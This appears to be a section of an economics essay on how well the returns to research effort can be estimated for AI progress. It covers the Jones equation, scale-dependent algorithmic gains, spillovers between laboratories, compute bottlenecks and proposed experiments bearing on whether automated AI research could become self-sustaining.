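The AI cases differ from the company panels mainly in their data. The panels had hundreds of firms whose research budgets changed little from year to year, while AI has a handful of companies whose budgets multiply and are unknown to outsiders.

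### From research capital to r

The Jones equation looks very different from Griliches's equation for a firm's output, but if λ is 1 it implies almost the same relation between research and technology. Multiplying both sides by A to the power β gives

$$A^{\beta-1}\frac{dA}{dt}=\theta I$$

The left-hand side is the rate of change of A^β, divided by β. Adding up both sides over time, as Erdil and colleagues do for any value of λ, gives

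$$A(t)^{\beta}=A(0)^{\beta}+\beta\theta\int_0^t I(s)\,ds$$

The integral is all the research done since the starting date, with no depreciation. If earlier research built up the starting level of technology in the same way, the whole right-hand side is βθ times K, the sum of all research ever done. Then

$$A=(\beta\theta K)^{1/\beta},\qquad \log A=\text{constant}+\frac{1}{\beta}\log K$$

When λ is 1, r equals 1/β, so the returns to research effort are a research capital elasticity, like Griliches's γ, for a stock that never goes out of date. An r of 0.32 means that doubling all the research ever done would raise productivity by 25 per cent. If λ is below 1, the stock is the sum of I^λ instead of I, so a burst of research adds less to it than the same research spread over several years.

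Using a γ from the company studies as r can understate r, because a firm's elasticity leaves out what other firms learn from its research. In the 2019 update of the American spillover study, the elasticity of output was 0.015 with respect to a firm's own research capital and 0.231 with respect to its neighbours'. If every firm had 1 per cent more research capital, output would therefore rise by about 0.25 per cent, which is close to the r of 0.25 for the American economy. The match is partly luck, since the two estimates cover different research and different output, but it shows how much a firm's own elasticity can leave out.

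The company studies also allow for depreciation, which is probably slower for society than for the firm. Suppose research spending has grown by 5 per cent a year to 100 and then stays at 100, and the elasticity of output with respect to the research stock is 0.1. With 15 per cent depreciation, the stock is 500 when spending levels off and can never exceed 667, so output rises by at most 3 per cent. Without depreciation, the stock is 2,000 and doubles in twenty years, which raises output by 7 per cent, and both keep growing after that. The two stocks grow at the same rate while research spending grows steadily, so they are hard to distinguish in past data.

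A forecaster also cannot apply the r of 0.25 for the American economy to AI, because r depends on the units of progress. If economists measured technology by the square of algorithmic efficiency, r would double. Erdil and colleagues note that it may be unclear whether a series, its logarithm or its exponential is the right measure. This ambiguity causes no problem in the 2026 calibration, where a change of units that doubles r also halves s, the points gained on the capabilities index from better algorithms. But because r depends on units, an r of 1 for algorithms does not conflict with an r of 0.25 for national productivity.

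### How sensitive the 2026 calibration is

In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, AI progress becomes self-sustaining if one more point on the capabilities index raises research effort by more than 1/(6.5r). When r is 1, this threshold is 15 per cent, and the estimated gain is about 9 per cent. The next table replaces the calibration's threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency with other published figures. The last two columns also change the assumption that research effort triples each year.

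| Yearly gain in efficiency | r if effort triples | Threshold if effort triples | Threshold if effort doubles | Threshold if effort grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 1.5 | 0.37 | 42% | 26% | 61% |
| × 2.5 | 0.83 | 18% | 12% | 27% |
| × 3 | 1.0 | 15% | 10% | 23% |
| × 10 | 2.1 | 7% | 5% | 11% |

With effort tripling, the 9 per cent figure is far below the threshold at the lowest yearly gain, equal to it at a gain of about sevenfold, and above it at the highest. The conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining therefore depends on a growth rate for which published estimates differ more than sixfold.

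The gains of 1.5 and 2.5, for small and large training runs, cover only the first stage of training, while the tenfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues attribute to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, covers the whole process. If the effort behind that process more than tripled, combining the tenfold gain with a tripling of effort would overestimate r.

### Algorithmic progress that depends on scale

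Ho and others (2024) estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find where this gain came from. They changed one component at a time in a small transformer, the design behind current language models, and measured how much computing the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements they tested saved less than half the computing.

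The improvements' effects also overlapped. The predicted gain from multiplying their separate effects, including the switch from the older LSTM design, was 21.7-fold, but the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of less than 100-fold for small models, even with a generous allowance for innovations they did not test.

When both designs were trained at several sizes, the transformer needed about 8 times less computing than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. The value of a better rule for dividing computing between larger models and more training data also depended on scale. Later refinements of the transformer saved about the same proportion of computing at every size.

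Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 computing levels, and these two changes made up 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. That share is much less certain than the finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, because they extrapolated the share from models with at most 29 million parameters.

This matters for r because the computing used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. Suppose a new design's advantage over an old one rises with the 0.2 power of training compute. Once companies have adopted the new design, efficiency measured against the old one will rise by 33 per cent a year even if research stops, while efficiency measured against the new one will not rise. If total measured efficiency and research effort both triple each year, removing this 33 per cent gain lowers r from 1 to 0.74 and raises the threshold from 15 to 21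 per cent.

The growth of computing is thus a confounder, much like the shared opportunities in the spillover studies. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, conclude that it biases estimates of r upward for anyone who wants to know what research would achieve with a fixed supply of computing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

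$$C=\min(A,T)\times T$$

Here C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Better algorithms increase capability only while A is below T. If T stops growing, capability cannot exceed T².

Companies may have developed algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected their computing supply to keep growing. With a fixed supply, they would have reason to look for algorithms that work well in small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Past data cannot show how productive that search would be, because the leading companies have never had to rely on it.

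### Ideas shared between laboratories

AI companies also learn from research they do not pay for. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, gives the example of residual connections, a technique that transformers took from computer vision. A measure of effort that counts only the leading companies omits such contributions. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than company research, so including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise r. If all relevant effort doubled each year instead of tripling, r would be 1.6 instead of 1. The correction should be smaller if outside ideas are less useful, as they may be when nobody has tested them at large scale.

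Sharing has the opposite implication for a company that expands alone. Suppose four equal companies learn everything from one another. If one doubles its research, the total effort behind their shared pool of ideas grows by only a quarter. An r estimated from growth across the industry would overstate what that company could achieve by automating its own research, unless its rivals did the same.

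### Beyond the observed range

The most important forecasts concern a much larger change than any in the table of cases. The number of American researchers rose about sixfold between 1960 and 2017. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million if AI systems reached expert level and took as much computing power to run as they do today. They divided the 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) that the company could generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that AI systems used on a day's research task, and allowed for a tenfold error either way.

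Small differences in the assumed function have large effects over such a range. Forethought considered an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.83 between researchers and computing. The table compares this with the Cobb-Douglas value of 1 for a laboratory that initially spends equally on the two inputs and keeps its computing fixed.

| Increase in researchers | Research effort, σ = 1 | Research effort, σ = 0.83 |
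|---|---|---|
| × 10 | × 3.2 | × 2.8 |
| × 1,000 | × 32 | × 10 |
| × 1,000,000 | × 1,000 | × 24 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | × 32 |

The two predictions differ by about 12 per cent for a tenfold increase, which would be hard to detect in data on a few companies, but they differ 42-fold for a millionfold increase. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ ranged from below zero to above 2.5, so they cannot show which prediction is right.

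In an online discussion, a reader objected that the ratio of researchers to computing had already varied by orders of magnitude without either becoming a severe bottleneck. The Forethought report's author found this persuasive evidence against values of σ below 0.83 in the simple model. He thought it less persuasive if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, because the number of useful experiments would then not have grown nearly as much as computing.

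How computing is treated can also reverse a forecast made from a single set of estimates. Ho and Whitfill estimated r from counts of research papers, and their central values were between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues averaged the underlying exponents, which gave 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, and assumed that the AI workforce would grow in proportion to software quality. Each doubling of quality would then take 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months.

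That calculation leaves out any bottleneck in computing. Ho and Whitfill point out that if computing has an elasticity of two-thirds and its supply is fixed, their estimates of r should fall to a third of their value, which would put them all below 1. With the same λ and β, each doubling would then take 46 per cent longer than the one before, and nine doublings would take more than 23 years.

The Jones equation also sets no limit on how much research people or machines can do at once. With an unlimited workforce, it predicts immediate, unlimited progress, even though some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the existing level of software limits what additional research can achieve, but Ho and Whitfill note that this version is harder to estimate.

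Even rapid progress in part of the work may not last. Cunningham and colleagues describe a training process with two necessary steps whose computing costs add up. If the steps cost the same and AI systems make one of them ten times cheaper, the process becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. It cannot become more than twice as efficient unless the other step improves too.

Replacing people with AI systems could also make the old estimates too low. Ekerdt and Wu found that the average ability of American researchers fell as their number grew, but copies of one AI system would all be equally able. More capable systems might also make discoveries that no number of weaker ones could. On the other hand, the existing estimates of r measure how much less computing it takes to train a system. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much computing each one uses, and nobody knows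 whether research reduces both amounts at the same rate.

### The case for wide priors

The company and national studies suggest that the prior for AI, meaning the range of values considered plausible before looking at new data, should be wide. Several estimates in the table of cases changed by a factor of about three, even though those studies had output records that outsiders could check. An r calculated from a few rounded growth rates deserves at least as much doubt. If the true value could be anywhere from one third to 3, the threshold in the 2026 calibration could lie anywhere between 5 and 46 per cent.

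Some of those changes reflect different questions, so a factor of three may overstate the error. But the published ranges for AI are already about as wide. Chan and colleagues list Ho and Whitfill's 90 per cent intervals for r as 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. These intervals assume that the Jones equation is correct and that papers are a good measure of effort. Allowing for errors in either assumption would widen them.

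Given the British tax results, a prior for AI should put little weight on research effort having no effect. The record is much less useful for choosing the prior's central value, because its elasticities measure different kinds of progress.

### Whether AI research is easier to measure

The opposing view is that elasticities from manufacturing are of little use for AI research, which moves faster and is better recorded. Large changes in AI companies' budgets should make the effect of research easier to see, and a new training method can show its value in months. Benchmarks measure performance directly, so they don't require a price index, which may miss improvements in quality. Stockfish's daily tests, for example, allowed Erdil and colleagues to estimate λ and β separately.

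This is a good argument against using the old elasticities as forecasts, but a weaker one for thinking the old biases have gone away. Large changes in inputs help only if the inputs do not all change together, and in the 2026 calibration staff, computing and algorithmic efficiency all triple each year. Stockfish did not have that problem, and its developers published their records. AI companies publish far less, so the calibration had to use the growth-ratio method, which was misleading even for Stockfish.

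### What experiments could settle

If the historical inputs all rose together, more years of the same data will not separate their effects. Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are now the best way to make progress on the question, though they do not claim that experiments alone will settle it. A laboratory could give researchers randomly assigned computing budgets, test whether algorithms developed in small training runs still work in large ones, or test how much of the measured progress comes from better data.

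Evidence from the British size limit supports this argument, because comparing firms on either side of the limit gave a larger effect of research on patents than ordinary regressions did for the same firms. Randomly assigned budgets would be better still, because firms could not choose their budgets as they might choose their side of a size limit. Random assignment would also remove the common trends that weaken Whitfill and Wu's estimates.

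The British case also shows the limits of experiments. Its results apply mainly to firms short of cash, and an experiment with teams that already have plenty of computing may likewise not reveal much about teams that have almost none. Teams in one company also share ideas, so teams with small computing budgets may benefit from discoveries made by teams with large ones, which would make computing look less valuable than it is. Testing methods at the largest scale requires a full-sized training run, which few organisations can afford. No company can hire a million expert researchers as a test, so the effect of a vast AI workforce would remain an extrapolation until one existed.

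Experiments are also limited by their length. One lasting a few months could estimate σ and λ, which describe how research responds immediately to more people or computing. It would provide little evidence about β, because ideas become harder to find only as progress accumulates. But the experimental estimate of λ could then help estimate β from historical data. Erdil and colleagues show that if λ is known, one can calculate β from the level of technology at three dates and the research done between them, even when growth has not been steady.
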